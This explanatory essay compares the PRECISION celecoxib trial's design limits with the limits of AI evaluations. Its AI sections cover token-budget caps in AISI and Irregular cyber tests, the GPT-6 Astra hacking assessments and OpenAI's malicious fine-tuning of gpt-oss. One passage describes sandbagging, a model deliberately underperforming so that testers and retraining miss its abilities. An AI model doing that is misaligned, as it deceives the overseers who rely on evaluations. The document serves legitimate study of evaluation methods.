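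Like VIGOR, the trial had no placebo group. Nissen and colleagues explain that one would have been unethical, because participants had needed an NSAID for at least six months. They accept that the trial cannot show how any of the drugs compares with taking nothing. According to the FDA's *CDER Statement* (2018), the agency had already concluded in 2005 that both older and newer NSAIDs raise the risk of clots. So a drug found to be no worse than naproxen may well be about as harmful as naproxen.

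### The limit on celecoxib's dose

Critics of PRECISION focused on the doses. Investigators could raise the dose of naproxen or ibuprofen for any patient still in pain, but they could raise celecoxib only for patients with rheumatoid arthritis, who made up a tenth of the trial. The medical news site the limbic quotes a Professor Jones, who argued that if all three drugs are riskier at higher doses and only two can be raised, the results will probably favour celecoxib. Earlier trials had also found harm from celecoxib at 400 to 800 mg a day, two to four times what most people taking it in PRECISION received.

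Steven Nissen, who led the trial, and his colleagues concede that the dose limit may have given celecoxib a safety advantage, but they add that average doses of the other drugs were also below the maximum. Nissen told MDedge, in *PRECISION exonerates celecoxib*, that patients got FDA-approved doses and could go up to the maximum local regulators allowed. For osteoarthritis, regulators capped celecoxib at 200 mg a day, the amount most patients in ordinary practice take anyway, though usually in one dose rather than two.

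The complaint about unequal dose increases is correct, but the increases were small. On average, patients on naproxen and ibuprofen took about 14% more than the starting dose, compared with about 5% more on celecoxib. In the pooled placebo trials, the hazard ratio was 1.8 for celecoxib at 200 mg twice a day and 3.1 at 400 mg twice a day. If risk rises as steeply with dose for the other two drugs, the unequal increases would have lowered celecoxib's hazard ratio against them by roughly 7%. Correcting for this raises the hazard ratio against naproxen from 0.93 to about 1.0 and its upper confidence limit from 1.13 to about 1.2, which is still within the noninferiority margin.

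Whether the starting doses were fair matters more, and the pain results give some indication. On a 100-point scale, average pain fell by 9.3 points on celecoxib, 9.5 on ibuprofen and 10.2 on naproxen. Naproxen's advantage was statistically significant but far too small for patients to notice. So celecoxib was probably not much weaker than its comparators at these doses, although so many people stopped taking their drug that the pain scores are hard to trust completely.

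The investigators' reply is convincing for someone with osteoarthritis who takes 200 mg a day. It doesn't help anyone who takes more.

Aspirin use may also have favoured celecoxib. Almost half of the participants were taking it when they enrolled, and ibuprofen and naproxen may block aspirin's effect on clotting. Garret FitzGerald, a pharmacologist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies NSAIDs, noted that nobody knows who kept taking aspirin throughout the trial. Penn Medicine quotes him as saying that many biases in the trial "favor Celebrex and interact with each other". Nissen and colleagues found no sign that the results depended on aspirin use, but they had not designed the trial to test this and did not assign aspirin at random.

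### People who stopped the drug or left the trial

The investigators had planned for 40% of participants to stop taking their assigned drug, but 68.8% did, and 27.4% left follow-up early. On average, people took the drug for 20 months and stayed in follow-up for 34.

When patients stop taking their assigned drugs early, the measured difference between the drugs shrinks, which helps the sponsor of a non-inferiority trial. If no patient had taken any tablets, the results for celecoxib would have been very close to those for naproxen.

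The dilution formula from the discussion of run-ins gives a rough size for this effect. If people took their drug 60% of the time and the drugs made no difference once people stopped taking them, an upper limit of 1.13 in the whole group corresponds to about 1.22 among people taking the drug. The on-treatment analysis gave a similar upper limit of 1.15. Both are below 1.33, so stopping the drugs early probably does not overturn the main result, even though the two biases could add up.

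The people who left follow-up are harder to account for. The trial counted about 200 events in each group, but more than 2,000 people per group left early. If those who left the celecoxib group later had more heart attacks than those who left the naproxen group, a modest difference could have changed the result. Similar proportions left all three groups, which is reassuring, but Nissen and colleagues accept that they can't rule out this kind of bias.

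The participants were also at lower risk than expected. The investigators had assumed that 2% would have an event each year, but the actual rate was about half that. More than three-quarters of participants had risk factors but no established heart or artery disease. But PRECISION was much larger than the placebo-controlled trials. An upper limit of 1.13 would mean about 3 extra events per 1,000 people over two and a half years, given naproxen's rate of 2.5%.

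PRECISION is less conclusive about heart attacks alone, the outcome that caused the alarm in VIGOR. There were 76 nonfatal heart attacks on celecoxib and 66 on naproxen, a hazard ratio of 1.14 with a confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.59.

### The FDA's decision in 2018

In April 2018 the FDA asked a joint meeting of two of its advisory committees whether PRECISION had "demonstrated comparable cardiovascular safety" for celecoxib. Pink Sheet (2018), a trade publication, reports that they voted 15 to 5 that it had, with one abstention, though they also discussed the trial's limitations. FDAnews' *Joint Advisory Committee Votes Celebrex Trial Demonstrated Safety* reports that some of those who voted no thought it an overreach to conclude safety from non-inferiority. One of them, Neil Farber, also wanted better statistics.

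In June the FDA approved a new label that includes the trial's results. The agency said that celecoxib at its lowest dose, 100 mg twice a day, was about as safe for the heart as moderate doses of naproxen and ibuprofen. It warned that doctors cannot extend the finding to higher doses, because too few participants took them and the heart risk of NSAIDs rises with the dose. The trial also did not include people with a recent heart attack or a new stent.

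Nissen and colleagues had called the same celecoxib doses "moderate", and Reed and Nissen still did in 2019. The FDA's wording is better, because a doctor who reads that moderate doses are safe might reasonably include 400 mg a day, which the label allows for rheumatoid arthritis. The average dose in PRECISION was 209 mg, so hardly anyone in the trial took 400 mg for long.

The best evidence on 400 mg therefore comes from the small placebo-controlled trials, which suggest a raised risk but don't measure it well. There is good evidence that celecoxib at 200 mg is not much worse for the heart than naproxen or ibuprofen, but neither PRECISION nor the pooled trials compared that dose with placebo. The Hospitalist quotes Nissen's view that starting on 200 mg may be the safest approach for arthritis patients who need an NSAID. His advice fits PRECISION because it applies only to people who would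 otherwise take naproxen or ibuprofen.

PRECISION could have tested 400 mg within the approved limits if the investigators had enrolled mainly people with rheumatoid arthritis. But rheumatoid arthritis is much less common than osteoarthritis, and the trial already took about ten years.

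## AI hacking tests under a computing limit

PRECISION provides little evidence about high doses of celecoxib, and tests of whether AI models can break into computer networks have a similar gap. Testers cap the computing a model may use on each attempt, but a real attacker may be willing to pay for more. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured how much these caps affect the results.

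### How a test works and how a budget ends it

AISI uses two kinds of hacking test. Its narrow tasks are self-contained problems that each test a particular skill. Its *cyber ranges* are simulated networks, built by experts, in which the model has to carry out a whole attack step by step. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, starts with the attacker already inside the network, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial network.

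In both kinds of test, the model works as an *agent*. It writes a command, a program runs the command and returns the result, and the model uses the result to write its next command. Testers measure all this text in *tokens*, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. When the total reaches the inference budget, the program stops the attempt. Some testers limit the number of turns, the time or the spending instead. If the model reaches the limit before the goal, the attempt counts as a failure, however close the model was.

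Caps on computing keep tests affordable and make models easier to compare. Until late 2025, they also didn't seem to distort results much, because most models soon lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a mistake, and a bigger budget mainly let them flounder for longer.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that this had changed. AISI and Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, each reran some of its private tasks with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both also let the models condense their earlier work to keep track of long attempts. About 8% of AISI's tasks were unsolved at 10 million tokens but solved by 50 million. Runs at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which is unlikely to deter a criminal.

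AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also limited models on cyber ranges to 100 million tokens per run, and AISI thought the models would probably have gone further with more. Even with that limit, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed two of the ranges, The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

### What a test misses when it stops early

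On AISI's narrow tasks, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. In other words, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points:

success rate = a + b × log₂(budget)

Here *b* is the gain from one doubling. As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. If those two points lay on such a line, each doubling would add about 5.4 percentage points, and the line would continue like this.

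| Budget per attempt | Success rate | Extra tokens since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | 5% | |
| 10 million | 17.5% | 8 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 40 million |
| 250 million | 42.5% | 200 million |

Each fivefold increase in the token budget adds 12.5 points but requires five times as many extra tokens as the one before. On this line, how much a test understates what an attacker could do depends on the ratio of the attacker's budget to the tester's. An attacker with ten times the testers' budget would score about 18 points higher, whether the testers stopped at 2 million tokens or at 50 million.

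Growth of this kind can also look like a plateau. Testers who raised the budget from 50 to 60 million tokens would gain only 1.4 percentage points, far too little to notice in a few dozen runs. They might conclude that the model had reached its limit, even though a budget of 500 million tokens would have taken it to 48%. To check usefully for a plateau, testers have to multiply the budget several times over.

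The line must eventually flatten, since no success rate can pass 100% and a model may be unable to do some tasks however many tokens it uses. But a test that stops while the rate is still rising can't show where the line flattens. AISI mentions a test by the research group Epoch AI in which a model kept making progress on rebuilding existing software with budgets of up to a billion tokens.

An attacker can also use tokens for more attempts instead of longer ones. Suppose every attempt at a task has a 5% chance of success with 2 million tokens. Twenty-five attempts would use 50 million tokens and have a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. But a 5% average could also mean that the model always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others, in which case repeating attempts wouldn't help. Short attempts seem useless for long attacks, however many there are. No model that AISI tested completed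 The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Irregular has proposed using the *cost per success* to choose a budget. This is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI expects it to fall at first as the budget grows, because very short attempts rarely succeed, and then to rise as hopeless attempts run longer. AISI suggests that testers look for the budget where it is lowest.

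The budget with the lowest cost per success is a good guide to what a criminal trying to save money would do, but it can understate what a model can do. On the line above, with a limit of 2 million tokens per attempt, a success takes 20 attempts on average, or 40 million tokens. With a limit of 50 million, it takes about three attempts and could use as many as 167 million tokens. A tester who considered only cost would stop at 2 million tokens and report a 5% success rate. A hostile state that badly wanted to get into a particular network would presumably pay for the longer attempts.

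### Other kinds of task

AISI's July 2026 study, *More compute, more capability*, tested AI agents with larger computing budgets on software, mathematics, academic questions and health care as well as hacking. It used seven benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in all, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

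| Kind of task | Budget | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Raised from 1 to 10 million tokens | Performance up about 25% |
| Mathematics and academic questions | Raised to 5 million tokens | Performance up about 22% |
| Narrow hacking tasks | Raised beyond 10 million tokens | About 8% of tasks solved only at this level |
| Health care (HealthBench) | Raised beyond the usual budget | No further gain |

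AISI explains the health result by saying that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work. A model that writes a program can run it, see it fail and try again. It has no comparable way to check its medical advice, so thinking for longer may just produce a longer answer. In March AISI had noted results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, suggesting that the gains might not hold for all software tasks either.

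The study also compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run on each task with the time a skilled person would need. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, longer tasks took more tokens. Very roughly, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week, though tasks varied a lot around this trend. A fixed token limit will therefore tend to cut off the longest and hardest tasks first, much as eligibility criteria tend to remove the sickest patients.

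### Why caps hold newer models back more

Newer models gained more from large budgets. AISI found that they usually solve harder tasks, succeed more consistently and sometimes need fewer tokens, but they did worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. The first two improvements matter most in long attempts. If a model gets stuck after a million tokens, another 49 million won't help unless it can notice its mistake and recover.

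AISI summarises a model's ability with its *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the most capable models, the same increase in tokens raised the horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it is probably an extrapolation beyond the longest task. In AISI's earlier analysis, the longest narrow task took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more. AISI also wrote then that without the 2.5-million cap, success rates were too high for it to calculate horizons at all. It is much less doubtful that the horizon rises steeply with the budget.

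AI also appears to improve faster when tests allow a larger token budget. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. According to The Decoder, the horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and every 67 to 91 days at the smaller one.

AISI knows that the 2.5-million-token limit understates what models can do, but has kept it for some tests so that it can compare models over time. The July results weaken that argument, because a token cap lowers newer models' scores more than older models' scores and so narrows the gap between them. Similarly, an active run-in can lower the relative risk of harm as well as the absolute rate.

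AISI advises publishing a curve of the success rate at each budget instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the final score is a lower bound on the model's ability. If the curve has been flat over a large increase in budget, it is more plausible that the model has reached its limit. A rising curve shows how fast the score was still climbing, but like the FDA's warning on the sacubitril-valsartan label, it doesn't show how far off the reported figure is.

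The practical objection is cost, because although one long run is cheap, a reliable curve needs many tasks and several runs of each. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for a test by checking whether a model still solves harder tasks when it gets more tokens. It is also trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. In the meantime, it asks testers to at least state the limits they used.

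### GPT-6 Astra in two assessments

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was about to release. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Whether a model meets either condition depends heavily on what counts as "hardened".

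Irregular tested the model in September, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, a suite that uses current software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws in widely used products, and Irregular concluded that attackers could use the model to do real damage. But it solved no challenges in Elite, the hardest category, and its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

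The difficulty categories are predictions, and GPT-6 Astra solved a larger share of the Hard challenges (39%) than of the Medium ones (30%). Scores also differ between versions of the suite. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that the older model solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%), while the later report has it solving 34 of 226 (15%). Because the model was the same, the difference must come from changes to the challenges, changes in how Irregular ran them, or chance.

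AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports a result that looks very different. It describes a new range with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra broke into it in all 11 completed runs and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months on the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

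The two assessments of GPT-6 Astra differed in almost every condition that could affect the result.

| | Irregular, September 2026 | AISI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Many separate real products, plus simulated attack scenarios | One simulated company network |
| Level of security | Varied, up to "fully hardened" | Followed many good security practices |
| Starting access | Varied with the challenge | More than AISI intended, because of a setup error |
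| Computing used | No budget given | Median of $429 and 42.6 hours per success |
| Safeguards | Not stated | Switched off |
| Result | 86 of 226 challenges, none of them Elite | Success in all 11 completed runs |

The two testers may mean different things by a hardened target, so their differing results don't show that GPT-6 Astra learned to defeat such targets between September and December, or that either tester made a mistake. A company network contains many machines and accounts, and an attacker may need only one oversight among them. A single well-protected product offers fewer chances, so a model that can't break into it could still break into a network that follows many good practices.

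The budgets may also have differed. In the March study, Irregular's most expensive runs cost nearly $100. If Irregular used similar limits in September, GPT-6 Astra may have run out of tokens on some of the hardest challenges. By AISI's figures, at least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successful runs cost $429 or more. With a limit of $200 per run, those six would have failed, and the success rate would have fallen from 100% to at most 45%.

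The safeguards are another possible explanation. Irregular had tested GPT-5.6 Sol in a setting meant to bring out its full ability. It may have done the same for GPT-6 Astra, but it didn't report whether it had. The testers may also have used different versions of the model. Earlier in the year, AISI had found that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a range that no model had completed before.

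Since so many conditions changed at once, nobody can say which mattered most. But the results don't contradict each other, because the model's failure under Irregular's conditions doesn't show that it would fail under others. AISI's finding fits the second part of OpenAI's definition better than the first, because one simulated network is not "many" real systems. According to Constantin, AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold.

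Eleven successes in 11 runs are also compatible with a true success rate as low as about 72%. AISI counts only completed runs, which would overstate the model's success rate if some of the other runs stopped while it was failing. Either point would matter if Zero Energy were measuring an average, but it tests what an attacker could achieve, and one success would have been enough for that.

### How hacking tests can overstate danger

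Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the Zero Energy network. Without this important obstacle, a model's success is less informative. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run lasted 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra's lasted 15.4. Many real companies would have some chance of noticing an intruder in that time and shutting it out. AISI's earlier ranges also had no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms.

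Irregular's results suggest that defenders could make a considerable difference. In its tests of evasion, which include avoiding detection, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although the newer model was better at nearly everything else Irregular measured. Tests on an unguarded network therefore cover the skills that have improved most but leave out evasion, which has hardly improved. The research organisation RAND argues in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that testers should move beyond passive targets to networks with active defenders, and AISI has said it is working on this.

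The setup error is harder to assess. Thesis9 describes it as a head start for GPT-6.2 Astra. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, its failures show that the extra access wasn't enough for a weaker model, but the Astra models may still have needed it. Only runs on a corrected network could show whether they did.

Real products can also be easier to attack in a test than in use. In a test by Irregular, GPT-6 Astra found a way to run its own code in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off a layer of protection that ordinary users have on. Irregular acknowledges that a real attacker would have needed to defeat that layer too. RAND also saw one model save time and money by building on progress that a different model had made against the same target. That could happen in a real attack, but in a test it would inflate the second model's score unless the testers reset the target first.

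AISI switched off the safeguards and measured what the model can do without them. That is the right thing to measure if attackers might remove or get around the safeguards, but the result is much weaker evidence of what someone could do with the public version. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report on Zero Energy, makes the same distinction.

Most of these conditions favoured the model, much as CAST's run-in favoured the heart drugs. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is therefore more reassuring, provided its computing budget was large enough, and the Astra models' success is somewhat less alarming.

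However, many real networks are much easier to break into than Zero Energy. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers often used cheap open-weight models, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. A test on a hardened network could understate the danger to an organisation that hasn't fixed its known weaknesses, even though nobody was defending the test network.

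## AI developers' own tests: refusals, tools and retraining by an adversary

The attackers that the NCSC described often used open-weight models, which they could change freely. A developer that tests only the version it releases may therefore be testing a model that a determined attacker would never use. Its testers may also count a refusal as a lack of ability, leave out helpful tools or allow too few attempts.

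### Four ways to miss what a model can do

Refusals can hide how much a model knows. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss, on questions that asked for long answers about biological threats. The released model scored 0% because it refused to answer. A version trained further in biology, which no longer refused, scored higher than the experts, who scored about 20%.

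Refusal is also a poor guide to which models know more. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured knowledge and refusal separately in 12 commercial models. Models with similar knowledge of hazardous chemistry and biology differed markedly in how well they resisted persistent requests. Filters that the company runs around the model blocked some of the answers, and such filters aren't included when somebody downloads a model's weights.

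Missing tools can lower a model's score just as much. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from hacking, a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a certain kind. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and a better procedure for using them, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts.

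The number of attempts can change a score even when the model and its tools stay the same. In a test of AI research skills, Google DeepMind at first gave a model one attempt at each task and reported a score of about 0.15. The score rose to about 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow several attempts. Allowing several attempts is realistic if the user can tell which result is best, as a programmer often can, but less so if every failure might alert the victim.

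Finally, the tests leave out retraining by an adversary. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, and malicious users can train an open-weight model to be better at harmful tasks. Someone who uses a closed model through its developer's servers has far less freedom to alter it, unless they steal the weights.

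### A human adversary and a model acting on its own

How hard testers need to try depends on the threat. Redwood Research distinguishes two kinds of elicitation. *Human-bounding* elicitation estimates the most that a human adversary could achieve by prompting a model, giving it tools or retraining it. *Generalization-bounding* elicitation estimates how dangerous the model itself might be if something in real use triggered behaviour that never appeared in testing.

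*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) says a developer may be able to justify claiming that its testers outdo human attackers, provided the testers have advantages the attackers lack. For example, the testers might retrain the model and use a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. Publishing the model's weights removes most of this advantage.

Setting an upper limit on what the model itself can do is harder, because there is no human opponent to outdo. Testers have to get close to the limit of the model's ability, including what it can do by methods that no person would think of. Redwood Research gives the example of AI agents that, in a test of research engineering, checked their score about eight times as often as people did. Training such agents to copy people could make them perform worse and so hide some of their ability.

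A model might also *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly on a test. Retraining can correct this, but only if the model also sandbags on the tasks used in training. Suppose testers have ten dangerous tasks, train the model on five and test it on the other five. If the model sandbags on only one task, and that task is among the five used for testing, the training may not correct it.

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss addressed only the human adversary. Even a perfect result would say little about what the model might do unprompted.

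### How OpenAI retrained gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes on 5 August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They call this *malicious fine-tuning*. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model.

OpenAI's researchers imagined an adversary with technical skill, good training software, access to specialised data and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the original training of the larger model at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about $4 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The imagined adversary could have paid for the same chip time, so it mainly lacked expertise. The researchers used the company's best training methods, which few criminals could match.

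Wallace and colleagues produced one version of the model that no longer refused, and two more with extra training. The biology version practised browsing the web and answering expert questions, and the hacking version practised on 264 security puzzles. They left out the third danger that OpenAI tracks, AI that improves itself, because they thought the model was far from the threshold and that retraining would not help much.

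The question was whether either version would reach "High", the level below Critical in OpenAI's safety framework. In biology, a High model would meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat.

### Biology results

The table combines results from the paper and the model card.

| Biology test | Score for human experts | Retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts |
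| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 63% at the 80th percentile, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Above 63%, below 80% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% on average | Above the average |
| Errors in published lab protocols (ProtocolQA) | 42% for the median expert, 54% on a stricter measure | Below both |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% at the 80th percentile | Below the experts |

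On the multiple-choice test, the result depends heavily on which expert score the model is compared with. The retrained model did better than about four-fifths of individual experts but worse than a score based on the experts' most common answer to each question, and a developer could truthfully report either comparison.

Wallace and colleagues relied heavily on a comparison with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High. If retrained gpt-oss was no better than o3, it was below High too. On the four tests in their main comparison, retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on the multiple-choice test and lower on the other three. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average.

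That argument depends on the judgement about o3 being right. METR (2025) reviewed the methods at OpenAI's request and described o3 as close to the High threshold. It pointed out that o3 had already beaten the experts on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. Much of the case for both models therefore rested on their trouble with lab protocols. In response to METR's advice, OpenAI corrected the ProtocolQA test and trained gpt-oss on similar problems, but the model still fell short of the experts.

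METR also asked OpenAI what results would lead it to classify a model as High. OpenAI replied that it decides through a "holistic process", and later that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, which it did not share. Outsiders can therefore see how the model scored but not how much better it would have had to do to be classified as High.

### Hacking results

Retraining helped much less in hacking. On professional-level puzzles, the retrained model improved only slightly, which could be due to chance, and scored 3 percentage points below o3. No model succeeded without help in any of the five simulated networks.

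The objection that a test allowed too few attempts is weaker here than for many company tests, because the researchers counted a puzzle as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. A puzzle that the model solves on only 6% of attempts would count as solved about half the time. The researchers estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional puzzles. An attacker searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one attacking a live system would risk discovery.

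Wallace and colleagues give sensible reasons why the retraining did so little. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Web browsing gave the model useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, which the model had already been trained extensively to overcome. The researchers also tried other ways to raise the score, but none added more than four percentage points.

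But their tools were simple, and the training puzzles included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Other researchers had already found that hacking agents do better when they can divide work among several helpers. According to the model card, the hacking scores are probably lower bounds, since better tools or elicitation could raise them substantially.

### The release decision and the choice of rivals

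OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field. To assess whether the release would make open-weight models in general more dangerous in biology, the company also compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to what was already available, and that the added risk was small.

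The comparison was uneven because OpenAI retrained gpt-oss and gave it web browsing but did neither for the three rivals. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. With the same treatment, the rivals would presumably have scored higher, and gpt-oss would have added even less risk. The imbalance is therefore no reason to suspect that OpenAI understated the added risk, just as the low dose of enalapril in PARADIGM-HF was no reason to suspect hidden harm.

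The timing of the comparison is more troubling. At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model, and SecureBio found that retrained gpt-oss generally did better than that model. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through the process, and OpenAI cites them as confirmation that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do. If gpt-oss had been released earlier, OpenAI might have found that it did significantly advance what open models could do, even though gpt-oss would have been just as dangerous.

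Comparing a model with its rivals also doesn't measure how dangerous they all are. PRECISION had the same limit, because a painkiller that is no worse than naproxen can still cause heart attacks. If each new open model is allowed to be slightly more capable than the last, a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any one release looking like a significant step. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and say that developers should also consider absolute risk.

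One safety researcher outside the company thought there was about a 25% chance that gpt-oss really met the High threshold for biological and similar weapons, but still tentatively supported its release, partly because it would help safety research.

### How much effort was enough

OpenAI let outside reviewers suggest only improvements that it could make within 14 working days, using data it could obtain. An attacker who has the weights can keep working on them for years. METR made 17 recommendations within OpenAI's limits. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, but METR's table shows eight, apparently because METR considered its request for clear thresholds only partly met.

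The reviewers also did not consider adversaries with more resources than the one OpenAI had imagined. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes its version. A malicious user who started from that version would need far less money and skill. This scenario is more plausible than one involving a well-funded terrorist, because nobody in it needs both a large budget and bad intentions.

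The researchers also did not fully test what gpt-oss could do if an adversary restored the data that OpenAI had left out of its training. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of some other biology data. To check the effect of this reduction, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without the halving, and found little difference in biology. They take this as a hint that an adversary would gain little by adding more biology data. But they did not put the filtered documents back, and they accept that doing so might have raised the scores further.

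The study sets a reasonably convincing upper limit on what a small, skilled group could have done with gpt-oss in August 2025. That limit is much less convincing for a state, or for anyone using methods invented since. OpenAI's researchers went well beyond what they describe as the usual practice for open-weight models, which is to report how often the released version refuses unsafe requests.

### Later open-weight releases

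Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), published a year after the release, describes gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model known to its authors whose developer had reported such tests before release. Some developers may have run similar tests privately, but users and regulators can't rely on unpublished results.

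Experts increasingly agree that developers should test retrained versions of their models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for analysis of the harm an open-weight model could do after malicious retraining. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) says worst-case tests of retrained models are necessary before release. It argues that developers have to consider the whole range of versions others might make from their models.

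There is less agreement on how to do this retraining. Even a single method involves many choices, such as how long to train, and each could change the result. Two developers could therefore both report that they had retrained their models, even if their efforts were very different. According to the Singapore document, researchers still don't know how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

### Company reports and their critics

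Tests of closed models have some of the same problems. In 2025 critics argued that reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on their dangerous capability tests mostly do not support the companies' conclusions. The critics mainly objected that the companies published scores, many of them high, without explaining why those scores showed that a model was safe.

OpenAI, for example, wrote that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create biological threats, but did not say what test result would have shown that they already could. It also said that its models did not do well enough on professional hacking puzzles to be dangerous, although one of them had solved 70%. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results in biology, chemistry and related fields without comparing them with human scores. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it said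 that one of its biology tests was too easy to rule out danger. In its next report, it used the same test without repeating the warning.

The critics also found signs of weak elicitation. On part of a test of AI research skills, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for one version of Claude and 0.24 for its successor. METR had earlier got 0.51 from the older version. The gap between the two testers' scores for that version was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two versions. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, which may be a fair explanation, but it didn't say what caused the difference. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also gave models only one attempt at AI research tasks, although Anthropic had once planned to allow ten.

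The critics chose these examples because they looked bad, and said that companies reveal too little about their methods for anyone to judge how typical the examples are. High scores can also exaggerate danger. Most of these tests are short and self-contained, while a real project may take weeks and require someone to remember what went wrong earlier. A company could reasonably set a high pass mark for that reason, but it would need to say so.

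OpenAI's answers to METR about its thresholds are the closest to a company reply, but they do not resolve the main complaint. Some practices have changed. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as High in biology and chemistry. When it warned about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability in 2026, it no longer asked outsiders to accept test scores as proof of safety.

Barnett and Thiergart propose a broader remedy, in which regulators would require developers to list the assumptions behind their tests, including that elicitation was adequate, and to justify each one to outside experts. If the justification was too weak, development would have to stop. This would at least focus the argument on whether the assumptions are justified, although it isn't obvious who would have enough expertise and independence to judge that.

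### What companies promise about elicitation

Since a 2024 summit in Seoul, 12 AI companies have published frameworks that describe how they intend to manage catastrophic risks. The frameworks now have some legal weight. California, for instance, can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework.

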